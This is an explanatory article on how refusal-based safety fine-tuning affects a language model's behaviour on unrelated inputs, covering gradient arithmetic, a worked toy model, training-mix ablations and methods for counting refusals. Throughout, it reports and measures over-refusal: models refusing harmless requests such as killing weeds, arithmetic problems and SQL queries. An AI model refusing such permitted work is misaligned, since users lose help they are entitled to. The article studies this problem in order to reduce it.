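# How safety training examples change a language model's behavior on unrelated inputs

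## Safety examples, shared weights and what counts as unrelated

A large language model computes its answers from weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the model learns to continue ordinary text, and developers then train it on examples of the responses they want. Some of these are safety examples, which are meant to change how the model handles harmful or sensitive requests and most often pair a harmful request with a refusal. Developers add them because a model trained only to be helpful will usually help with crimes too. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) read the first 50 answers such a model gave to malicious instructions and found that 44 were unsafe.

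Safety examples may also change how a model responds to requests that have nothing to do with harm. Spillover is a change in behavior on inputs outside the subject of the safety examples. Safety data is localized when it changes behavior only on the kind of request it was meant to address.

### Examples, pairs and mixtures

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. For each example the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the desired response a low probability, and then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. A safety example and an ordinary one have the same form:

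| | Request | Response to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Safety example | Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. | An apology, a statement that the assistant cannot help with breaking the law, and an offer of help with something legal |
| Ordinary example | Write a step-by-step guide to repotting a houseplant. | A numbered list of steps |

The first row comes from Bianchi and colleagues, who took 2,000 questions that testers had asked to provoke a chatbot. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and, as the teacher model, wrote the responses used to train another model. The second row is made up for comparison.

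In preference training, each example holds a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a widely used method that needs no reinforcement learning. Its loss falls as the model favors the accepted response over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen reference copy does. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, used 10,000 pairs that rank a refusal above a harmful answer and 10,000 pairs on harmless prompts. In one version of the harmless set, a helpful answer ranks above a refusal.

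Developers combine all this into a training mixture. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, and found that 500 to 1,000 were enough to make the model's answers much less harmful. Larger mixtures have similar proportions. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Two safety sets, CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, supply about 3 percent of the SFT examples and over 9 percent of the pairs. Most of the rest teaches skills such as coding, science, tool use and following precise instructions.

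### Why one example can move every answer

An ordinary (dense) network uses the same weights to respond to every prompt, so a training step that makes the model more likely to refuse the burglary request may also change its answer about the houseplant. A short formula gives the approximate size of the change.

Let f(x′) be any number the model computes for an input x′, for instance a score for refusing. Its gradient, ∇f(x′), lists how fast that number changes as each weight changes. Let ∇L(z) be the same kind of list for the loss on a training example z. One step of gradient descent on z, with step size η (eta), moves the weights by −η∇L(z), and so

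Δf(x′) ≈ −η ∇f(x′) · ∇L(z)

The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. To first order, the effect on x′ is zero only when this sum is zero, meaning the two gradients are orthogonal. Gradients are not random directions, since every request in a chat model arrives in the same format and many open with the same few words. If they were random, they would be very nearly orthogonal in a space of billions of dimensions, which would be a decent theoretical reason to expect the effects of safety data to stay localized.

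The formula is a good approximation for small steps. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues used it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) to trace which training examples had lowered the loss on a given test example. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, so optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step, need an adjusted version.

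*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) splits the effect of the same step on x′ into three factors. The first depends on the model's current prediction for x′, the second on how far its prediction on the training example is from the target, and the third on how similar the two inputs are, as measured by the model's gradients. Spillover depends mostly on the third factor. In the paper's digit network, a step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the answer "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, and barely changed the predictions for dissimilar digits.

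Preference training also lowers the probability of the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland show that when the rejected response was already unlikely, most of the lost probability goes to whatever output was already most likely. Even the accepted response can become less likely.

### A refusal model with three weights

A model small enough to work through by hand shows the mechanism. It has three inputs, each on or off: a harmful word, the request phrase "write a step-by-step guide", and a constant that is on for every request. The model adds up the weights of the inputs that are on to get a score s, and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). All three weights start at zero, so it refuses every request with probability 0.50.

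Suppose we now train the model for one step, with step size 1, on the burglary request and a refusal. The target is 1 and the model gave 0.50, so each weight whose input is on rises by the difference, 0.5. All three weights become 0.5, and the burglary request now scores 1.5. The houseplant request shares two of the inputs, so it scores 1.0. A request to multiply 17 by 6 shares only the constant, so it scores 0.5.

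| Request | Inputs on | Start | After one refusal example | After one helpful example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a house | word, phrase, constant | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Repotting a houseplant | phrase, constant | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 17 times 6 | constant | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The last column comes from one more training step, on the houseplant request with a helpful answer. The target is 0 and the model outputs 0.73, so the weights of the phrase and the constant both fall by 0.73, to about −0.23. The weight of the harmful word stays at 0.5 because the request doesn't contain that word.

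Helpful examples also affect other requests. This one pushed the arithmetic question below its starting point and undid nearly all of the gain on the burglary request. A second round of the same two examples gives 0.56, 0.32 and 0.41. The gap between the burglary and houseplant requests widens because only the harmful word distinguishes them, and its weight never goes down. This is the reason to include harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) does this by filling the same sentence template with harmful or harmless terms.

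Real models show the same pattern. Zbib and colleagues trained five models on refusals alone and measured how often they refused 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts. Three of the models passed 80 percent within 10 training steps and the other two within 30. When the training data also included helpful examples, selected versions refused about 90 to 93 percent of harmful prompts and 14 to 23 percent of harmless ones. ALLaM and Fanar ended up refusing fewer harmless prompts than before any of this training (Fanar's rate fell from 28.8 to 14.0 percent), as happened with the houseplant prompt in the toy model. The rate at least doubled for the other three.

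The toy model leaves out a lot. Its constant input guarantees that every example affects every request, but in a real network the size of any such common component has to be measured. Its inputs are fixed, whereas a language model learns its own features and can change them during training. The toy model also makes one decision and sees two examples, while a language model chooses hundreds of words in a row and sees thousands of examples in batches.

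It also starts undecided, which exaggerates the far effect. A real model is already almost certain to answer the arithmetic question. If its refusal probability starts at 1 percent, the same rise of 0.5 in the score brings it only to 1.6 percent, and a test that counts refusals on a few hundred questions would probably miss that. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden shifts in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, and tracked how likely it was to refuse a request to describe how a hurricane forms. That probability reached about 10 percent in the early and middle part of training, although the model's general ability and the quality of its responses held up. They counted openings as short as "No" and "Sorry" as refusals, so some of that 10 percent may not be refusals.

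### From near inputs to far ones

"Unrelated" is a matter of degree. A near input is a harmless input that shares words or form with the safety examples, and a far input shares neither. In the toy example, the houseplant input is near and the multiplication input is far.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how refusal rates change as requests become less like the training examples. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests but keep everything else, so that a request about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. The harmless cues that remain, such as "Can you help me", are refusal triggers, which the model comes to associate with refusing. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless version at three levels, each less like the original than the one before. The model under test, a Llama 3 variant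 with its refusals removed, initially refused at most 4 percent of these requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused 100 percent of the closest versions and 96 percent of the most distant. When the training mixture also included ordinary examples, it refused 71 percent of the closest versions and 45 percent of the most distant.

Refusals become less common as inputs get less related to the safety examples, but the decline is slow and doesn't always follow the order a person would expect. Ranking inputs by how related they look is a guess about gradients, and it can be wrong. In another experiment with the same model and Alpaca as the ordinary data, Xue and colleagues found refusals on 57 percent of general chat requests, 96 percent of grade-school arithmetic problems and 99 percent of database queries in the language SQL. They point out that SQL is full of words like "drop", "inject"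 and "execute", which make it close to the safety examples in vocabulary, whatever its subject. Vocabulary doesn't explain the arithmetic refusals. Perhaps the Alpaca examples, which are general instructions, protected the chat requests they resemble and did little for word problems. A Qwen model trained the same way refused 30 percent of the arithmetic problems and 43 percent of the chat requests, so the order also depends on the model.

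Three kinds of behavior can change on a near or far input. The most visible is refusal. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

Safety training can also reduce general ability, especially reasoning accuracy, a loss called the safety tax. A model can become overcautious without this loss. After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model of Bianchi and colleagues scored 77.1 on the reading test BoolQ, against 77.2 with none, yet it gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless questions containing alarming words, like "How can I kill weeds?". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), however, describes measurable losses of ability and attributes them partly to safety updates that overlap with directions in weight space on which existing skills depend. Its remedy applies the one-step formula directly by removing the part of each safety gradient that lies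 along those directions.

The last is character or conduct: tone, candor, and readiness to flatter or moralize. The refusal in the first table apologizes and brings up the law, and a model might pick up that manner more widely than the decision to refuse. It is well established that narrow harmful data can shift conduct this broadly. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on sets in which half the examples were flawed, for instance bad medical advice or insecure code, and an automated grader rated the resulting models as more "evil". Those were not safety examples, so the results show only that narrow data can have such broad effects.

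### Few causes and narrow effects

It is easy to confuse how many training examples produced a behavior with how widely those examples affect the model. In the toy model, a single example causes the entire first rise in refusals, yet it raises the probability of refusal for every request.

Research on data attribution mostly starts from a given behavior and scores training examples by how much each contributed to it. *STRIDE* (2026) finds that the influence on a given output concentrates on a small fraction of the training examples, though those same examples may still affect other outputs. When Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the bad conduct fell substantially, so a minority of the data was driving a broad change.

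Some behaviors have many causes. The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an attempt to remove broad behaviors from a model by ranking 25,000 SFT examples by their estimated influence, deleting the top 10 or 25 percent and retraining. Often this did no better than deleting examples at random. Near-copies make it even harder to count the examples behind a behavior. Pruthi and colleagues note that deleting one of several copies probably changes nothing, even when the copies together matter a lot. A safety set may hold thousands of nearly interchangeable refusals.

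The best-known claim that safety data is localized concerns the forward question. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier family of open models, calls its safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest of its mixture, because when the developers removed the safety data, most skills stayed roughly the same and only the safety average moved much. "Orthogonal" here describes benchmark averages, whereas in the one-step formula it describes gradients. Orthogonal gradients would tend to leave the averages unchanged, but the averages can also stay flat without them, because shifts on individual questions can cancel out or affect behavior the benchmark does not score, such as a 10 percent chance of refusing to describe a hurricane.

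## How to test a training mix by removing or adding safety data

The most direct way to find out whether safety data changes unrelated behavior is to train the same model with and without it and compare the results. Researchers call this a mixture ablation. It doesn't require a theory about gradients or a guess about which examples matter, but every mix requires a full training run. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report that supervised fine-tuning took 6 hours on 32 GPUs for their 8-billion-weight model and 50 hours on 64 GPUs for their 70-billion-weight model. They ran their ablations of the fine-tuning data on the smaller model.

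Comparing existing models requires no new training, but it rarely isolates a cause. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers twelve public versions of Olmo 3. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the ordinary chat version gave unsafe answers to 3.0 percent of the prompts in a test called SORRY-Bench, compared with 8.9 percent for the version trained to reason at length. As the authors note, the two versions also differ in their training data and objectives, so the gap doesn't show the effect of reasoning training.

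### The procedure

A good ablation has five steps:

1. Choose the base model, the training settings and the tests, and write down how large a change would count as spillover.
2. Shuffle the full mix into a fixed order and train the model on it.
3. Delete the safety examples from that list, leave everything else in the same order, and train again from the same base model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several random seeds, each of which gives a different shuffle.
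5. Compare the two groups of models on every test, and set each difference beside the spread between seeds.

Choosing the tests beforehand guards against false positives. Someone who runs twenty tests at a 5 percent significance threshold should expect about one "effect" from chance alone. Choosing the tests after seeing the results also makes it easy to argue for either side.

The random seed can substantially change a model's score. Lambert and colleagues trained their small model with five seeds, and its average over all tests ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. Their large model, trained with three seeds, averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, so two runs at that size could differ by 2.6 points with no change to the data.

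A short formula gives the number of runs an ablation needs. Suppose each mix gets n runs, and the score on some test varies between runs with standard deviation σ (sigma). The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of

σ√(2/n)

*Olmo 3* (2025) scored each of 14 models three times to estimate how much scores vary from evaluation alone. The standard deviation was 0.88 points on IFEval, which checks by program whether a model obeyed instructions such as a word limit, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For a 1-point difference between two mixes to be at least twice its standard error, IFEval needs seven runs per mix and MMLU needs one. These are minimums, because retraining adds more variation.

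An average over many tests is less noisy than a single score because independent errors partly cancel. Real effects in opposite directions can also cancel, so researchers should report both the average and the separate scores for an ablation.

### What to compare the full mix with

Deleting the safety examples also makes the training shorter. Tülu 3's SFT mix had 110,983 safety examples out of 939,344, or 12 percent. Without them, the model gets about 1,700 fewer weight updates out of 14,700. Lambert and colleagues found that their models improved on average as the amount of SFT data grew, so a small loss after the deletion may have nothing to do with refusals. Other designs separate the two explanations:

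| Change to the mix | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove the safety examples | What happens if a developer simply leaves them out |
| Remove equally many random examples | How much of that comes from training on less data |
| Replace them with ordinary examples | Whether ordinary data would have been a better use of the same training budget |
| Replace them with another kind of safety example | Whether the kind of safety training matters |

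*Follow the Gradient* (2026), which tests ways to filter out training examples that make models less safe, includes the random-deletion control. Its results for a small Qwen model also show why a control needs repeated runs. The model scored 37.2 ± 7.4 on IFEval after training on the untouched mix, and 45.2 ± 0.7 after random deletion. A bad baseline run is a likelier explanation for the 8-point gap than random deletion making the model better at following instructions. For another small model in the same experiment, the baseline margin was only ±0.7.

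Replacing one kind of safety data with another works well for comparing kinds of safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. Both versions received the same amount of safety training and the same other post-training data. This design isolates the effect of the style of safety training, but it can't measure how safety training as a whole changes behavior on unrelated inputs, because neither version was trained without it.

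If ordinary examples replace the safety examples, the same teacher model should write their responses. Otherwise the ablation also compares teachers, and a change of teacher can shift the results on its own. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), changing who wrote the SFT responses raised a small model's general score from 63.7 to 69.0 percent.

Finally, results from one amount of safety data may not hold for others. *GR-SAP* (2026) mixed safety data into fine-tuning on mathematics problems, at ratios from 0 to 0.3. Models trained at a ratio of 0.1 were less harmful than those trained without safety data, but raising the ratio from 0.1 to 0.3 usually made them more harmful. With the GSM8K problem set, for example, Llama 3's harmfulness score rose from 0.86 to 8.07 percent. Comparing only 0 and 0.3 would have missed the best setting. Testing several amounts also helps distinguish an effect from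 noise, since a real effect should usually change with the amount in some orderly way.

### Removing the safety data from Tülu 3

The claim that safety data is "orthogonal" rests on one ablation of the 8-billion-weight model. Lambert and colleagues removed the safety sets from the SFT mix, retrained, and obtained these scores:

| Test | What it measures | Full mix | No safety data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
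| MMLU | Knowledge | 62.1 | 62.0 | −0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 46.8 | 45.5 | −1.3 |
| PopQA | Facts about obscure subjects | 29.3 | 29.5 | +0.2 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reasoning | 67.9 | 68.3 | +0.4 |
| HumanEval | Python programming | 86.2 | 84.5 | −1.7 |
| HumanEval+ | The same, with stricter checks | 81.4 | 79.6 | −1.8 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 76.2 | 76.9 | +0.7 |
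| DROP | Reading that requires counting or arithmetic | 61.3 | 59.4 | −1.9 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 31.5 | 32.6 | +1.1 |
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions | 72.8 | 71.0 | −1.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Chat, judged against GPT-4 Turbo | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Safety average | Six safety tests | 93.1 | 74.7 | −18.4 |

The safety average fell almost ten times as far as any other score. The other eleven scores changed by between −1.9 and +1.1 points. If the safety data had been harming general ability, removing it should have raised these scores, but they fell by 0.56 points on average.

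A small general loss is possible, but this experiment can't establish it. The overall average dropped from 60.1 to 58.0. The safety tests account for about 1.5 points of that and the other eleven tests for about 0.5. But the full-mix model in the table is the best of the five seeds, and the mean of the five is 59.9. Measured from that mean, the eleven tests account for roughly 0.3 points, which is as large as the gap between the best seed and the worst.

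The seed comparison covers only the overall average, so it can't show whether the changes on single tests are due to chance either. In the same experiment, Lambert and colleagues also removed, one at a time, the real user conversations, the mathematics data and a group of synthetic sets that teach specific skills. Scores on HumanEval, HumanEval+ and IFEval fell every time. Removing the mathematics data lowered the IFEval score by 2.2 points, more than removing the safety data did. A baseline run that scored high by chance would produce this pattern, as would shorter training on the smaller mixes, and neither explanation involves refusals.

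The TruthfulQA result doesn't fit the second explanation. In a separate experiment, TruthfulQA scores fell as the amount of SFT data grew, so shorter training should have raised the score, but it dropped by 1.3 points. Perhaps the safety data helps on this benchmark, because one of the sets, CoCoNot, includes requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer, and training on those might make a model less likely to accept a false premise. The drop could also be noise.

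The best evidence for the claim comes from five tests whose scores the developers did not look at during development. Without the safety data, the scores changed by between −0.7 and +0.3 points, and their average fell from 29.9 to 29.7. The largest drop was on BigCodeBench, a set of 148 programming tasks, where one task is worth 0.7 points. The 1.8-point drop on IFEval did not recur on a new test built the same way with different instructions, where both models scored 17.6. However, some of these tests are too hard for a model this size to reveal much about the effect of removing the data. For example, the full-mix model solved only 11.5 percent of the BigCodeBench tasks.

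The safety data the developers removed pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar. They report that such contrasts, including those in CoCoNot, kept the model from refusing safe requests. The ablation therefore tests a balanced set. Experiments by Xue and colleagues and by Zbib and colleagues suggest that a mix of refusals alone could have very different effects.

### A safety average can hide spillover

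Over-refusal could have only a small effect on the scores in the Tülu 3 ablation, because the developers include it in the safety average. Two of the six safety tests contain harmless prompts. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, and its score is the share of all 450 that the model handles correctly. The WildJailbreak test has 210 harmless prompts and 2,000 harmful ones.

Suppose that removing the safety data made the model answer 40 more of XSTest's harmless prompts, which would be a large improvement. The XSTest score would rise by 8.9 points, but the six-test average would rise by only 1.5. Readers would not notice that 1.5-point gain within an overall fall of 18.4 points.

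A combined safety score can hide opposite changes in its two halves, as happened with the later Olmo 3 models. Their developers report the two halves of the WildJailbreak test separately. Between SFT and the end of training, the share of harmless prompts that the 7-billion-weight chat model answered rose from 88.1 to 98.0 percent, while the share of harmful prompts it handled safely fell from 80.9 to 69.1 percent. The mean of the two barely changed, from 84.5 to 83.6 percent. This comparison isn't an ablation, because several stages of training separate the two versions.

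### Adding safety data in several doses

Bianchi and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on the same 20,000 general instructions plus six different amounts of safety data. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and PIQA covers physical common sense. The AlpacaEval column gives the percentage of 300 prompts on which ChatGPT picked the model's response over that of an older OpenAI model.

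| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 100 | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17 |
| 300 | 77.22 | 34.6 | 79.71 | 31.83 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 1,500 | 77.25 | 34.6 | 79.76 | 33.50 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

No column shows scores falling consistently as the amount of safety data increases. BoolQ stays within 0.4 points, and the AlpacaEval scores are all within two standard deviations of one another. With only 300 prompts, each AlpacaEval score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a modest loss on that benchmark could go undetected.

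The three other tests have a different weakness, which is that the model cannot refuse. The software that runs them compares the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers and picks the highest. This is how the BoolQ score could stay flat while the model became overcautious about killing weeds. These tests can show whether a model has kept its knowledge after safety training, but a test of behavior has to let the model write its own response.

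Falcon 7B, another model in the experiment, scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on BoolQ with each of the six doses of safety data than with none. These gains are weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because they all use the same baseline run. If that run scored slightly low by chance, every dose would appear to raise the score.

The only sign of a general loss came from a reward model, a program trained to predict which response people would prefer. On 50 ordinary instructions held out of training, it scored the responses of the LLaMA model without safety data higher slightly more than half the time. Bianchi and colleagues also replaced the safety instructions with the questions they were made from, such as "How do I break into a house?" BoolQ scores again barely changed, but the models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often.

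Safety data made up at most 9 percent of the mix. Bianchi and colleagues expect safety training to damage general performance at some amount, but they did not look for that amount. Two other experiments that varied the amount of safety data had similar results. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used an earlier Tülu model and found that more safety data improved safety "without sacrificing general capabilities". Bianchi and colleagues cite the other experiment, in Meta's report on Llama 2 (2023), for the finding that safety data has no significant effect on helpfulness if the mix has enough helpful examples. That condition fits the toy model in the previous section, where helpful examples offset refusals.

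### The Olmo 3 ablations

Olmo 3's developers tested much larger amounts of safety data. They began with a base mix of 100,000 SFT examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time, so safety data could make up as much as half of the resulting mix. They did this once for the chat model and once for the reasoning model, starting from earlier Olmo models. For preference training, they instead removed the safety prompts from a mix of 100,000 pairs.

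The next table shows their results beside Tülu 3's. Each number is the score with the safety data minus the score without it, so a positive number means the safety data helped.

| Experiment | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, SFT (removed) | +0.1 | −1.1 | +1.7 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Olmo 3 chat, SFT (added) | +1.7 | −0.1 | −9.2 | −5.7 | +1.0 |
| Olmo 3 reasoning, SFT (added) | +1.4 | −0.4 | −3.7 | +5.2 | +14.0 |
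| Olmo 3 chat, preference training (removed) | +1.8 | 0.0 | +17.5 | +4.6 | +10.0 |

Knowledge and mathematics barely move in any of the four. Coding and instruction following move a lot, and the experiments disagree about the direction.

In the chat experiment, adding safety data cut the HumanEval coding score from 23.2 to 14.0 and gave the lowest overall average of the eight categories, 27.0 against 29.0 for the base mix. The drop in coding was not specific to safety data, since adding data on precise instruction following cut the score to 14.6 and mathematics data cut it to 18.3. The scores may have fallen simply because doubling the size of a small mix with anything other than code dilutes the code.

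Dilution can't explain the preference-training result. The model's HumanEval score fell by 17.5 points when the developers removed the safety prompts, by only 2.6 when they removed the coding prompts, and by 16.8 when they added more coding prompts. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, the model scored 1.1 points higher without the safety prompts. A real change in coding ability should not produce this pattern. The large drops could come from how the model formats its answers on HumanEval, or from an unstable training run.

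The name "safety data" is also misleading in preference training. The Olmo 3 developers built many of their preference pairs by using a large model's response as the accepted one and a very small model's response as the rejected one. A pair with a harmful prompt may therefore teach the model to prefer the better-written of two refusals. Removing such pairs takes away training in quality as well as safety, which might be why the AlpacaEval score fell by 10 points. The developers caution that the subject of the prompts doesn't reliably predict which scores will improve.

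The 14-point rise on AlpacaEval in the reasoning experiment probably happened because safety examples are conversations, which gave the model practice in answering people. The base mix came from a dataset of mathematics, science and programming problems, with no ordinary conversation. Adding other conversations also raised AlpacaEval, by 19.5 points for real user chats and 11.2 for multilingual chat data. The rise is a welcome spillover from the safety data, and it accounts for nearly all of the gain in the experiment's overall average, from 39.2 to 40.9.

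These tables give one score per mix and don't show how much scores vary between seeds. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a better-controlled ablation of Olmo's preference data, on a 32-billion-weight model. It removes each of eight subject areas in turn and gives a margin of error for every result. The model is tested on introspection, which has no obvious connection to safety. Its score is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, and was 14.4 ± 1.6 with all the data and 11.5 ± 2.3 without the safety data. The drop of 2.9 points is about as large as its uncertainty, which is roughly 2.8 if the two margins are independent standard errors. Removing the multilingual data lowered the score by 6.1 points, and three other removals lowered it by between 2.5 and 3.3, so the effect of removing the safety data did not stand out.

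The "orthogonal" claim has held up through 2025 and 2026 for knowledge and mathematics scores. It remains unproven for coding and instruction following, because the shifts in the Olmo 3 experiments are too large to dismiss but too inconsistent to attribute to safety data. Repeated runs, with a control that removes or adds the same number of random examples, would settle the question. These ablations are weak evidence either way about refusals and tone on harmless requests, because most of their tests score only whether an answer is correct.

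## How to check for refusals of harmless requests

An ablation can reveal over-refusal if the models write their own responses to harmless requests and the developer counts the refusals. The count depends on which requests the developer picks and how they identify refusals.

### Requests that only look harmful

XSTest contains harmless prompts that people wrote to resemble harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues used 50 prompts from an early version. These include words with two meanings ("shoot a photo"), figures of speech ("kill time"), harmless targets ("kill weeds in my garden") and absurd questions about discrimination, such as why black olives are weaker than men. *CourtGuard* (2026) says the full test pairs such prompts with harmful ones, so that a model has to judge the intent of a request instead of relying on keywords.

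OR-Bench is much larger because a program generated its prompts. It has 80,000 prompts in ten categories of request that models commonly reject, a smaller set that is hard even for strong models, and some toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. Checking that many prompts by hand is hard, so a few of the refusals it counts as mistakes may be defensible.

Both tests consist mostly of near inputs. A model could do badly on them and still answer every arithmetic question.

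Bianchi and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 2,000 safety examples. Its benchmark scores stayed flat, but it gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 XSTest prompts, which are harmless but resemble unsafe requests. A rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could be closer to 40 percent. However, overcaution also rose with the number of safety examples, which suggests that the effect is real. All the models still responded to general-purpose instructions. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless examples like the XSTest prompts.

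Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe with 1,000 refusals on two Qwen models and Llama 3. The refusal rate on harmless prompts that look toxic rose above 20 percent, increasing during training along with the refusal rate on harmful prompts. They also measured the similarity between the model's gradients on the two kinds of prompt, which governs spillover in the one-step formula. The similarity was high from the start and hardly changed, so ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the model to separate them.

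### Keyword lists and judge models

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) converts each response to lower case and checks whether it begins with a phrase such as "sorry", "i cannot", "i apologize" or "no,". Such a list can both overcount and undercount refusals. It would count "No, it's legal to kill weeds" as a refusal, although that answers the question. It also lacks "I am unable", which began 96.7 percent of one Gemma model's responses to harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024).

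Alternatively, a judge model can classify each response as a refusal or not. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge, with instructions that a polite explanation redirecting the user counts as a refusal. By that standard, a model trained on a fixed refusal text refused 9.2 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts and 76 percent of the harmful ones.

Judge models usually agree with people more often than phrase matching does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both methods against labels that three of its authors assigned by hand to XSTest responses. WildGuard, a model trained to recognize refusals and harmful content, matched the labelers' consensus on 96.3 percent of responses, compared with 90.0 percent for phrase matching. WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5 percent on the full set of responses, which includes partial answers that the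 labelers disagreed about.

Safety training changes how a model words its refusals, so the error in phrase matching may differ between two models and not largely cancel out when they are compared. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that phrase matching undercounts refusals by fine-tuned models, to a degree that depends on each model's style. Phrase matching can also exaggerate the effect of training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), it found refusals in 0.4 percent of a base model's responses to XSTest, while the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 found them in 3.2 percent, probably because a base model does not refuse in standard phrases. For the fine-tuned versions, phrase matching usually found more refusals than the classifier did, so it would show a larger rise from the base model to a fine-tuned one.

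A careful test uses more than one judge model and checks their labels against a person's. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) used two judge models, neither from the company that made the tested model, and counted a response as a refusal only when both judges agreed that it was. A person who labeled 100 responses without seeing the judges' labels matched their consensus 91 percent of the time.

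### Ordinary tasks

To check whether a model has started to refuse arithmetic, developers should give it ordinary problems, such as those in GSM8K, and label each response for refusal as well as correctness. XSTest can't detect these refusals, and an accuracy score can't distinguish them from wrong answers, since both score zero.

These tests need many prompts because refusal rates may be low on inputs unlike the safety training examples. If a model refuses none of n prompts, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. That limit is 1.2 percent for 250 prompts and 0.3 percent for 1,000.

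### The refusal trigger study

The most extreme refusals on ordinary tasks appear in Xue and colleagues' March 2026 study of refusal triggers. The possible triggers in a request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, include the harmless actions "create a video" and "endorse my product".

They extracted the triggers in three steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in a harmful training request.
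2. It rewrites the request, keeping those events and changing only what it must to remove the harm.
3. The researchers submit the new version to GPT-4o as an ordinary request. If it does not agree to help, they repeat the extraction with another random seed.

The three levels of rewording differ in how much GPT-4o could leave out. At level 1, it had to keep every entity, event and action but could use other words. At level 2, it could drop one of these details, and at level 3, any number of them. By level 3, the filing cabinet request had become "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

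The training loss was α times the loss on refusals plus (1 − α) times the loss on harmless examples, so with α = 1 the model trains on refusals alone. The table shows the percentage of requests that a Llama 3 model and a Llama 2 model refused. The Llama 2 training placed a short, compliant-sounding opening before each refusal to teach the model to refuse even after it had begun to agree.

| Request | Llama 3, before | α = 1 | α = 0.2 | Llama 2, before | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
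|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

After training, changing only the wording of requests made almost no difference to how often the models refused. Refusals became noticeably rarer only when the rewording dropped events, so the models seem to have learned the content of the requests more than their exact phrasing. Llama 2 was already less likely to refuse level 3 requests before the training, which explains part of its decline.

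Xue and colleagues next trained Llama 2 on refusals alone and gave it ordinary chat requests from a set called Koala. They compared the hidden state at the last token of each request with those of the triggers. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer computes for each token (a word or word fragment). They measured cosine similarity, which is how closely two lists point in the same direction, and averaged it over all layers from the 15th onward. For each request they took the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers. Requests the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than those it answered were.

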